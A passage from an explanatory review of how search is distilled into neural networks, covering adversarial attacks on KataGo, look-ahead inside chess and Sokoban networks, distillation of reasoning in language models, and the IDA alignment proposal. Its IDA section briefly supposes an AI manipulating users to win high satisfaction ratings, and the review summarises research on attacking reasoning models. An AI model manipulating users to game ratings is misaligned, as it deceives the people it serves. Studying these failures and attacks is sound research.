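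| After nine rounds | Ring, continued from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from an early attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from an early attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

More search helped in every case where Tseng and colleagues tested two levels of it, and it helped most against attackers that had not learned to set deep traps. The gift attack also became less effective as KataGo searched more.

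In the arms race, each defender usually beat the attacker it had just trained against when it used 16 or more visits. With only 4 visits, the defenders often remained vulnerable to that same attacker, so even direct training on an attack did not replace the benefit of a very small search. The training also made the network weaker in ordinary play. The final defender lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits.

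The vision transformer's result counts against part of Wu's explanation, because its network misjudged rings even though it doesn't have to pass liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The high compute figure for the new attacker in the last row is less significant than it looks, because the transformer's training was short and the figure includes the compute used for the earlier attacker it was developed from. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same strengths and gaps. The other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are scarce in the training data, remains plausible for both designs.

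These experiments cannot show whether search contributes to the weakness, because every program in them learned from self-play and search together, and no experiment changed the teacher while keeping the games the same.

Tseng and colleagues mention that another group's mixture of convolutional network and transformer made fewer mistakes on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable. Tseng's group found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, so faster ways of finding attacks might make the defence more complete. Tseng's group also suggests training the program against a varied population of opponents instead of only against itself.

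No defence in these studies has made a Go program reliably safe from newly trained attackers. In December 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still used the attacks on KataGo and AlphaZero as leading examples of how trained game-playing programs fail. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

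## What the trained networks compute inside

A network that reproduces a search's answers might follow possible continuations internally, or it might match the position to thousands of learned patterns and play the move that usually goes with them. Ordinary games can't show which it does, but the difference could matter in unfamiliar positions, where a network that works out the opponent's replies could still reject a natural-looking move that loses. However, internal search could also favour overrated moves, as external search does.

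### The argument against internal search

Vendrov's post, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, answered an argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They argued that training favours simple policies, and that a search procedure with an objective is a very compact description of a complicated policy. Training should therefore tend to produce networks that search. Vendrov disagreed, for these reasons:

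1. The usual measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a behaviour. It ignores how long the program takes to run.
2. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each decision. Vendrov's example is 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.
3. A search spends much of this budget on candidates that it then rejects. The network could use the same computation to run a better policy directly.
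4. Gradient descent favours short descriptions weakly, if at all, so the brevity of a search doesn't make up for its cost.

Gradient descent should therefore usually produce direct computation, perhaps "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". Vendrov allowed for exceptions in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes, where search is efficient compared with the alternatives. Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network, because it learns from a search.

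A single pass through the network can't contain AlphaZero's full search, but it could contain a much smaller one with cruder evaluations. A network that stored every tactic as a separate pattern would need a great many patterns, while a few layers that work out the opponent's best reply could work in all kinds of positions.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that efficient searches rarely try out whole plans one by one. They use heuristics, many of which work for any goal in the same environment. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit helps decide which paths to try first, wherever the exit is. A network could learn such a heuristic once and use it for many problems.

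Wentworth's other argument was that search is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle consists of shorter routes, and finding each one is also a search problem. A procedure that accepts any goal can call itself on the parts, so one compact mechanism replaces many specialised ones. Wentworth expected training to favour compact mechanisms because they fix fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement them. In the comments on Vendrov's post, the reply to a similar argument was that gradient descent favours functions with a low norm (roughly, small parameters), which need not have short descriptions. The argument from recursion also seems weaker in chess than in everyday planning, because the overall goal in chess never changes, although subgoals such as trapping a queen do.

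They also disagreed about the word "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. Wentworth meant any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Vendrov objected that this definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by calculating the answer without trying candidates. A post from November 2022, *Searching for Search*, concluded that researchers did not yet know what "search" is.

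Experimenters have mostly tested for look-ahead, which is narrower than search. A network has look-ahead if it represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. To count as searching, it would also have to compare several lines of play.

### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of look-ahead in a network from Leela Chess Zero, used without its search. The network learned from the MCTS results of an earlier Leela network, so it is a product of distillation. It is a transformer with 15 layers, and each layer has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. The final score of a move depends only on the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands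 on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

From 900,000 puzzles, researchers selected 22,500 that Leela solved but that were difficult for a much smaller network. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information stored at h4.

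To test this, the researchers made a copy of each puzzle that differed by a single piece or pawn. They chose changes that made the original puzzle's correct move bad but barely affected the small network's output, so that simple pattern matching would probably not detect the difference. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered version, a method called activation patching.

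In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

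One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the player's second move to that of the first. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Jenner and colleagues also used a probe, a small model trained to extract specific information from the activations. It identified the landing square of the second move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

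*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The signal was weaker for later moves and faint by the fourth. In 609 puzzles with two first moves of about equal strength, patching a square from one line often made the network favour the other line, even when the square belonged to a later move. This suggests that the network compares lines to some extent, which is closer to a search.

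The stronger Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues tested often chose the correct first move of a mate in five, a longer sequence than those in which Cruz found signs of look-ahead. It probably relies partly on familiar mating patterns, unless it looks further ahead than Cruz found.

The look-ahead may also be less general than it appears from the averages. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This was true of only 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were generally much weaker when the squares differed. Cruz found that one attention head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate and another when it did not. A collection of specialised mechanisms is closer to Vendrov's picture than to a single general search procedure, even though some of them represent future moves.

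### Right answers that the last layer discards

A network can also compute the right continuation and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. The researchers read out the move it would choose after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. Its playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last and 2,268 after the last. But in many puzzles, the network would have chosen the right move after an earlier layer and ended up choosing a wrong one.

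The same standard of difficulty produced 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In every forgotten puzzle, the network found the rest of the solution once it was given the correct first move. Signs of look-ahead were still present. A probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value network also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

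About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network generally preferred safe play. They measured how the moves favoured by each layer affected features such as king safety and threats, as defined by an older version of Stockfish. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers gave increasing weight to the player's own safety.

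To test whether this preference caused the mistakes, they added a fixed vector to the activations just before the last layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They calculated the vector's direction from ordinary games and tuned its strength on a general collection of 10,000 puzzles. With the vector added, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that collection. In the general collection, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

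With the vector, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the vector does more than undo the override. Puzzles usually reward aggression, so a more aggressive network should do better on them anyway. It might still play worse in full games, like the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained on puzzle solutions. Better evidence for the override comes from a similar change near the start of the network. On the forgotten puzzles that this change recovered, the middle layers' answers stayed much the same, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the last layer.

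### What this means for a network fitted to visit counts

The network learned to match the search's visit shares, so it could have inherited its mistakes from the search. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings. On average, the right move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had been in the training data, the training targets would have favored the right move. The mistakes are therefore cases of lost correction rather than errors inherited from the search.

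The engine's results with different amounts of search confirm this. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the right first move. In the last column, the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer guide the search.

| Positions searched | Ordinary network | Probabilities from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
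| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. In the other rows, a small search corrects most of these mistakes, unlike KataGo's mistakes with rings, which persisted through very large searches. The last layer slows this correction by lowering the prior of the right move.

The training loss explains why gradient descent would keep such a layer. The last layer raises the average cross-entropy with the search's visit shares from 1.72 to 2.22 in the forgotten puzzles and lowers it from 1.03 to 0.52 in the solved ones. The harm and the benefit are both about 0.5 per position, so across these two kinds of position the layer reduces the average loss whenever solved puzzles are more common. Training minimises that average, and a preference for safe moves can reduce it while spoiling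 the answer in rare positions. If those positions become common, as they might against an unusual opponent, the preference could do more harm than good.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the cause in only one of them. Miłosz and colleagues recovered near misses by fine-tuning, and they conjecture that the fine-tuning counteracts the same override.

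Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar mistake in the stronger network that Miłosz and colleagues used. *Chessformer* (2026) describes that network's design, which added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength. Lin and colleagues approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook guards this square". They removed or added features to trace which ones affected a move.

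In the main example from Lin and colleagues, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. This failure is unusual, because the network hardly ever missed a mate in one in the tests by Miłosz and colleagues. When Lin and colleagues added the feature for a guarding rook to the h7 square, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, so the network was using information about defenders sensibly. But when they erased the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network gave too much weight to defence. This resembles the older network's preference for safety, but the evidence comes from a detailed study of one position.

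Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, which they describe as parallel reasoning about different moves. The network's design encourages this separation because it scores each move from its start and end squares. The overlap was larger, at 13.7%, when both moves started from the same square. Separate calculations for each move are also compatible with pattern matching, so the low overlap is weak evidence for search.

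### Planning without a search to imitate

Leela may have learned to look ahead by imitating a search, but some networks have learned to plan without a search to imitate. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. These networks use a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues and learned only from rewards. Each network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its results back into itself, and it runs its three layers three times before each action.

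In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs formed routes across the board. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that was blocked.

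They then changed the activations to make the network follow a worse plan. In levels designed with a short and a long path, they marked the short path as unused and the start of the long path as part of the route. When they did this in the third layer, the player took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For pushing a box along a longer route, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. The network's actions therefore depended on the plans the probes had detected.

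In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a network of the same design on harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49% of cases. This rose to 82% when they counted a success in any of the three other directions, excluding those that immediately ruined the level. But they found no mechanism for comparing the values of competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a plan with heuristics and does not search in the strict sense.

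Sokoban is close to the exception Vendrov described, because its irreversible moves leave few safe shortcuts. The network can also get around the fixed budget by taking more steps. It sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, and its plan improves faster while it circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

These agents learned to plan without imitating a search, so Leela's look-ahead may not come from its teacher. To measure the teacher's contribution, researchers could train two chess networks of the same design on the same positions, one on visit shares and the other on game results alone, and run the same tests on both.

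Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how well planning carries over to larger levels. The original output layers accept only the training size, 10 × 10 squares including the outer walls, so the researchers replaced them with probes. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels (45%) within the original size, but only 64 of 484 (13%) that were larger in both directions. Larger levels are often harder, and the replacement was imperfect, so the drop doesn't measure the loss of planning alone. Another test used long zigzag corridors that needed little ingenuity. The network solved them all up to 15 × 15 squares but failed from 16 × 16 on, however long it was given to compute, a limit that an ordinary path-finding program would not have had.

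### Testing look-ahead in unfamiliar positions

The chess studies used ordinary puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues kept only those that the network solved. Their results show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does or whether it would in a position with no close match in its training data. Cruz left such positions to future work and could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned the pattern "sacrifice a knight on g6, then give checkmate on h4" would also store information at h4 and use it to choose the knight move, and both patching and probing would detect that information.

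Running the same tests on unfamiliar positions could help separate these explanations. Suitable positions already exist, such as the chess puzzles with extra queens that Mészáros and colleagues kept out of their network's training. Researchers could train a network on visit shares without those puzzles, then look for signs of look-ahead in both the puzzles it solves and the ones it fails. If the signs disappear in the failed puzzles, the look-ahead itself probably depended on familiar patterns, and the network would need training on a wider range of positions. If they remain, the fault probably lies in later layers, as in the forgotten puzzles, and a small adjustment there might be enough.

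## Language models trained on the results of search and long reasoning

A chess network does a fixed amount of computation for each move, while a language model does a fixed amount for each token (a word or part of a word) but can write many tokens before it answers. Each token takes another pass through the network and can build on all the text before it. Reasoning written out this way is called a chain of thought, and it is a form of amplification. A program can also amplify the model by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, or by running a tree search in which each move is a step of reasoning.

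Developers often train language models on the results of search and long reasoning. How closely this resembles AlphaZero depends on which results they use. A model trained only on final answers has to produce directly what used to take long reasoning, much like AlphaZero's policy network without search. If the training data includes the whole chain of thought, the model still reasons when someone uses it, so it can notice a mistake halfway through. Developers can also train on preferences, recorded when a search rated one reasoning step above another. The resulting model runs without the tree search but usually still writes out its reasoning.

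Even the closest case differs from chess, because few answers outside mathematics and programming have a check as reliable as the result of a game. Language models are also trained on so much text beforehand that researchers can rarely be sure a test is unfamiliar.

### Answers without the reasoning

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained Llama-2-70B-chat to answer without first writing out its reasoning. They ran a slow method with the same model on questions without known answers, and kept an answer only if it was consistent, either across repeated runs or after they reordered the input. They then removed the intermediate text and trained the model on the questions and the answers they had kept.

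The slow method varied by task. For two word puzzles, the model rephrased the question before answering it. For trivia questions that contained a misleading opinion, it first rewrote the question without the opinion. To judge which of two chatbot responses was better, it listed several criteria, scored the responses on each one and combined the scores. For school mathematics (the GSM8K test), it wrote out a chain of thought.

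| Task | Direct answer, before training | Slow method | Direct answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging responses, familiar source | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Judging responses, new source | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

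The student often did better than the slow method because it learned from filtered answers, which are more reliable than a single run. Practice also helped, since the model reached 69.5% on the last-letter puzzle when Yu and colleagues trained it on its own quick answers with the same filter. More than half of the gain on that puzzle was therefore possible without the slow method.

The two rows on judging responses come closest to testing lost correction. The student agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did, by 9.3 points on the source it had trained on and by 7.9 points on a new one, so it kept most of its lead. It used 4 tokens per judgement, while the slow method used about 2,000. But the new source was another collection of chatbot responses, which is a much smaller change than removing all of a chess player's normal pieces.

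In school mathematics the student learned nothing useful, even on familiar problems. A likely reason is that it can't do several steps of arithmetic in the few passes that a direct answer allows. Bad training answers can't explain the failure, because 57% of them were right. Yu and colleagues write that another method, which removes the reasoning steps gradually during training, does much better but still falls short of written reasoning.

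*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studied the same limit with networks small enough to train from scratch. A scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly and decides what to do with its outputs. The scaffold in this study estimated how likely the model was to reach a valid solution from each partial one, and judged proposed steps by the progress they made. The tasks were Sokoban and strings of correctly nested brackets. The four bracket types had frequencies of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in the familiar strings, and the unfamiliar strings reversed that order.

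The students had two layers and about 680,000 parameters, the same as the model inside the scaffold, and they could not match the scaffolded teacher's performance. AlphaZero's student is also no larger than the network inside its search. Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee for behaviour cloning that assumes the student can represent the expert's policy. A student of this size may not be able to, and if it can't, querying the teacher on more situations wouldn't close the performance gap.

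### Preferences from a tree search

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to AlphaZero's search but changed what the model learns from it. They used Mistral-7B, which they had first trained on mathematics and programming problems.

The search follows the PUCT rule, with the model's own probabilities as priors, and has no value network. A finished solution scores +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and at every step the search adds the model's estimate of the probability that the reasoning so far is correct. At each depth of the tree, the program then picks the candidate steps with the highest and lowest average values. Training uses direct preference optimisation to make the better step more probable relative to the worse one.

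The program uses visit counts to estimate the chance that each pair's label is wrong. If the step labeled better had 30 visits and the other had 10, that chance is 1 in 4. If both had the same number, it is 1 in 2, and the model learns nothing from the pair about which step is better. The model learns from two steps at each depth, whereas AlphaZero's network learns the visit share of every move.

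Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. On multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues also compared the method with direct tuning, which trains the model on the correct answers without any reasoning:

| Test | Before | Direct tuning | Search preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams (ARC-Challenge) | 60.6% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
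| Middle-school science (AI2 Science) | 70.9% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 54.1% | 79.3% | 74.8% |
| Science questions not used in training (SciQ) | 80.8% | 86.4% | 88.5% |

The 2.1-point lead over direct tuning on the unseen SciQ questions is about the same as the lead on the two familiar science tests. Keeping the written reasoning therefore gave no extra protection on SciQ, although SciQ is not very different from the science exams the model was trained on.

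Direct tuning scored highest on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, another test of general knowledge. Xie and colleagues suspect that when a model lacks a fact, a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to go wrong. In one of their examples, the question is what the atmosphere gains when people cut down rainforest. The original model correctly answered carbon. The trained model's reasoning also began with carbon, but continued that more carbon means more plants and more plants mean more oxygen, and its final answer was oxygen.

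Some of the trained model's mistakes in the runs above probably came from the search. In those runs, 81.2% of the search's training signals were correct. When Xie and colleagues gave the search reference solutions to work with, this rose to 97.9%, and the trained model's score on MATH rose from 32.2% to 34.7% with no change to the model's design.

Much of the search's accuracy depended on having an example answer to compare with. Without one, the model's estimates of its own reasoning on MATH ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A model would learn little from a search that relied on such estimates alone, on problems nobody had solved.

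Xie and colleagues compared the trained model with majority voting over many sampled answers, but not with its own search. On SciQ, voting levelled off at about 84%, below the trained model. On the harder MATH problems, extra computation at the time of use helped more than training did. Voting passed 35% and kept improving, while the model trained without reference solutions stayed near 32%.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

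One way to improve the teacher with less computation is to show it the solution. In this kind of self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given the solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's word choices without seeing the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the student can lose the habit of checking its work.

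The first experiment compared how a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model writes with and without the solution in view, on 100 problems that it often failed. Without the solution, it scored 30%, and its attempts averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 183 words of doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". With the solution, it scored 98%, used 1,873 tokens and wrote about 9 such words.

Kim and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without help, and another on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view. They tested both on contest problems:

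| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

All the training responses were correct, so the second copy didn't learn wrong answers from them. But it learned to write as if it already knew where the argument was going. If it makes a mistake on a new problem, it is less likely to stop and reconsider, which is a case of lost correction even though the model still writes out its reasoning.

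The researchers tested the role of doubt more directly by penalising ten such words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance fell in a similar way, though by less. The penalty also made the responses shorter, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from expressing less doubt and how much from doing less computation.

The success of self-distillation depended heavily on how familiar the test problems were. It had worked well in chemistry, where the training and test questions came from the same six types. In mathematics, where the test problems were new, a version that trained on the student's own attempts lowered scores by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised both slightly. In another experiment, with a different model, training on 128 problems or fewer quickly improved performance on those problems and made responses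 up to eight times shorter. But performance on unseen tests fell, and it fell further when there were fewer training problems.

The damage also grew when Kim and colleagues updated the teacher along with the student, as in AlphaZero's loop, with each confident student becoming a more confident teacher.

*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that look up facts before answering. Of 396 lookups that had helped a model reach the right answer, the teacher scored 251 (63%) lower when it already had the relevant fact than when it did not. A student trained to follow those scores would learn to skip lookups it needs. AlphaZero's search has no such private information, since everything it finds follows from the board, although the network may have too little computation to work it out.

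### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on a teacher's finished text has the usual problem of behaviour cloning, because it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's remedy to language models. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, explains a simple version:

1. The student writes its own attempt at a problem.
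2. The teacher reads the attempt. For every token, it gives the probability with which it would have written that token after the same preceding text.
3. The program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from that of the teacher's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the grade is −3.9. If the teacher gives it 60%, the grade is +0.18.
4. Training makes tokens with positive grades more probable and tokens with negative grades less probable.

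The average grade over the student's choices is the negative reverse KL divergence. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher gives low grades to the tokens that start the misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows naturally from the text before it.

Thinking Machines compares the teacher to the chess software that labels a player's moves from "blunder" to "brilliant". Chess software searches before it labels a move, but this teacher grades each token in a single pass, which is like having one AlphaZero network grade another with neither using search.

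On-policy distillation takes little computing and works well on standard tests. Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 problems with solutions written by another model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that more training on finished solutions would have needed 2 million problems and 9 to 30 times as much computing to reach that score. The Qwen3 team had earlier used on-policy distillation to raise a model from 55.0% to 74.4% on the same test with 1,800 hours of GPU time. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% and took 17,920 hours.

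Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested how much of this success comes from training on the student's own attempts. They distilled models with 8 billion parameters into models with 1 billion, varying one part of the training at a time. On familiar kinds of problem in medicine, science and arithmetic, the source of the training text made almost no difference. The best students averaged 72% when trained on their own attempts and 73% when trained on the teacher's.

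The source of the training text did matter on harder problems. In the arithmetic task, Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Piskorz and colleagues tested students on four-number problems after training with three numbers. Students trained on their own attempts scored 10–15% higher than those trained on the teacher's text. The theory of covariate shift would predict this, since harder problems produce more mistakes to recover from. However, the advantage did not reliably last. After further reinforcement learning on four-number problems, the best results came from students that had trained on the teacher's text. The experiment compared students only with one another, so it can't show how much of the teacher's ability they kept when the problems became harder.

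Much of the work on unfamiliar problems is useful for choosing a method but provides little evidence about lost correction. *Probing to Refine* (2026), for example, tested distilled students on four datasets left out of their training. Its method beat a rival by an average of 4.9% with one student model and 3.3% with another.

In the familiar tasks, the measure of disagreement mattered more than the source of the text. Students trained with the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices and has the same gradient as cross-entropy, scored 71–73% in every setting. Those trained with the reverse divergence scored from 35% to 72%. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the reverse divergence can lower a student's reward. In their experiments, a self-distillation method based on it became markedly worse at biology questions after about 100 training steps, while their cross-entropy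 method was more stable.

### Where the grades help

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured whether training on a teacher's grades would move a student towards right answers. At points where the student might continue in different ways, they let it finish the problem many times after each possible next token. The success rate for each token showed how training should change the student's probabilities. They then scored how well this ideal change matched the one the teacher's grades would produce. A score of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

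The average scores were between 0.03 and 0.06 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer, and between 0.001 and 0.012 on attempts that ended in a right one. The pattern was similar for both sizes of student and both tests, though in one of the four combinations the difference could have been due to chance. The teacher is thus more useful after the student has gone wrong, which is encouraging for distilling the ability to recover. But all the scores are close to zero, and many of the differences the teacher flags are matters of style, such as "four" instead of "4", which the grades don't separate from real errors.

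No single kind of teacher was best. Compared with the full solution, a summary of it nearly doubled the score of a student with 1.7 billion parameters but slightly lowered the score of one with 0.6 billion. Armandpour and colleagues think the smaller student needs every step spelled out. They also point out that updates are small wherever the student gives a token a low probability, so the teacher can strengthen a continuation to which the student already gives a moderate probability but can hardly introduce a new one. Similarly, a tree search rarely explores a move with a tiny prior.

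A teacher model may be able to recover from a student's mistakes even if its grades don't reflect that ability. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this on tasks that take many turns, such as simulated housework, online shopping and science experiments. When the teacher took over from situations the student had got into, it did better than the student in 11 of 12 combinations of models and tasks. But the same teacher was short-sighted when it graded the student's individual tokens. Each grade records only the teacher's immediate preference, whereas a takeover lets the teacher act and see what happens over several turns. Training the student on the grades can therefore fail to teach it a correction that the teacher is able to make.

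A stronger model is not always a better teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that if the teacher writes too differently from the student, its grades can become harmful noise. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a teacher given extra reinforcement learning improved the student even when the teacher solved none of the training problems. Another teacher, trained in the same way as the student, did not help even on problems it always solved. The paper concludes that the student learns where to be sure and where to keep several options open. If so, the student need not learn the teacher's wrong answers, and failures are passed on less automatically than in a network that copies the moves a search chooses.

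### Longer reasoning as a defence

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable. Language models show a similar pattern with longer reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in various ways. Although the models had no special training against these attacks, the attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. Important exceptions included some attacks designed specifically for reasoning models.

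Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Each additional sentence in a chain of thought is another place where an attack can take effect, whereas an opponent can't attack a chess program's search tree this way during a game.

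The benefit also depends on how familiar the attack is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and its tests across several models and types of attack support this. Models that were already robust gained the most. Less robust models began to benefit when the researchers weakened the attack enough to bring it closer to familiar data. The theorem-proving networks in *INT* showed a similar pattern, since search fixed most of their failures on short proofs but few on long ones. In both cases, the search or extra reasoning depends on how well the network can process the situation to begin with.

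These experiments changed how long a model reasons, but they did not train a fast model on the slow model's answers and then attack the fast model. The nearest result is the trivia test by Yu and colleagues, in which the student resisted misleading opinions slightly better than the slow method that taught it (81.3% against 76.0%). Distillation can therefore preserve resistance to at least one kind of misleading prompt. But the training and test questions came from the same collection, and nobody searched for new ways to mislead the student. KataGo networks trained against particular attacks also did well against those attacks, but then lost to new ones.

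## Iterated distillation and amplification: whether alignment survives the training step

A computer can check who won a game of Go, which gives a Go program a reliable training signal. Economic policy has no such test, and one person can't judge an AI's answer about it directly. Developers could train on something measurable instead, such as how satisfied users say they are, but an AI that pursues high ratings may learn to manipulate users. Christiano proposed IDA to produce training answers for problems like these. IDA only works if the fast model keeps the amplified system's aims as well as its skill, including in situations that training did not cover.

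### One round of the method

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a version that answers questions. Call the human H and the model X. One round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
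3. H combines the subanswers into an answer, A. The whole system of H and the copies is called Amplify(X).
4. X trains to give A directly when it receives Q, without the subquestions.

Suppose the question Q is which of two transit system designs is better. One copy of X could estimate construction costs, another could work out who would be served badly, and a third could look for risks. H then decides how much each consideration matters, which is partly a value judgement. X is supposed to learn these judgements from the answers, so nobody has to write them down as a reward function.

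At first the model, X, answers at random, so the human, H, has to answer questions without useful help. X learns to answer the easy questions, and its answers then help H with slightly harder ones, which X learns next. Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate H's decisions and produces the training answers in H's place.

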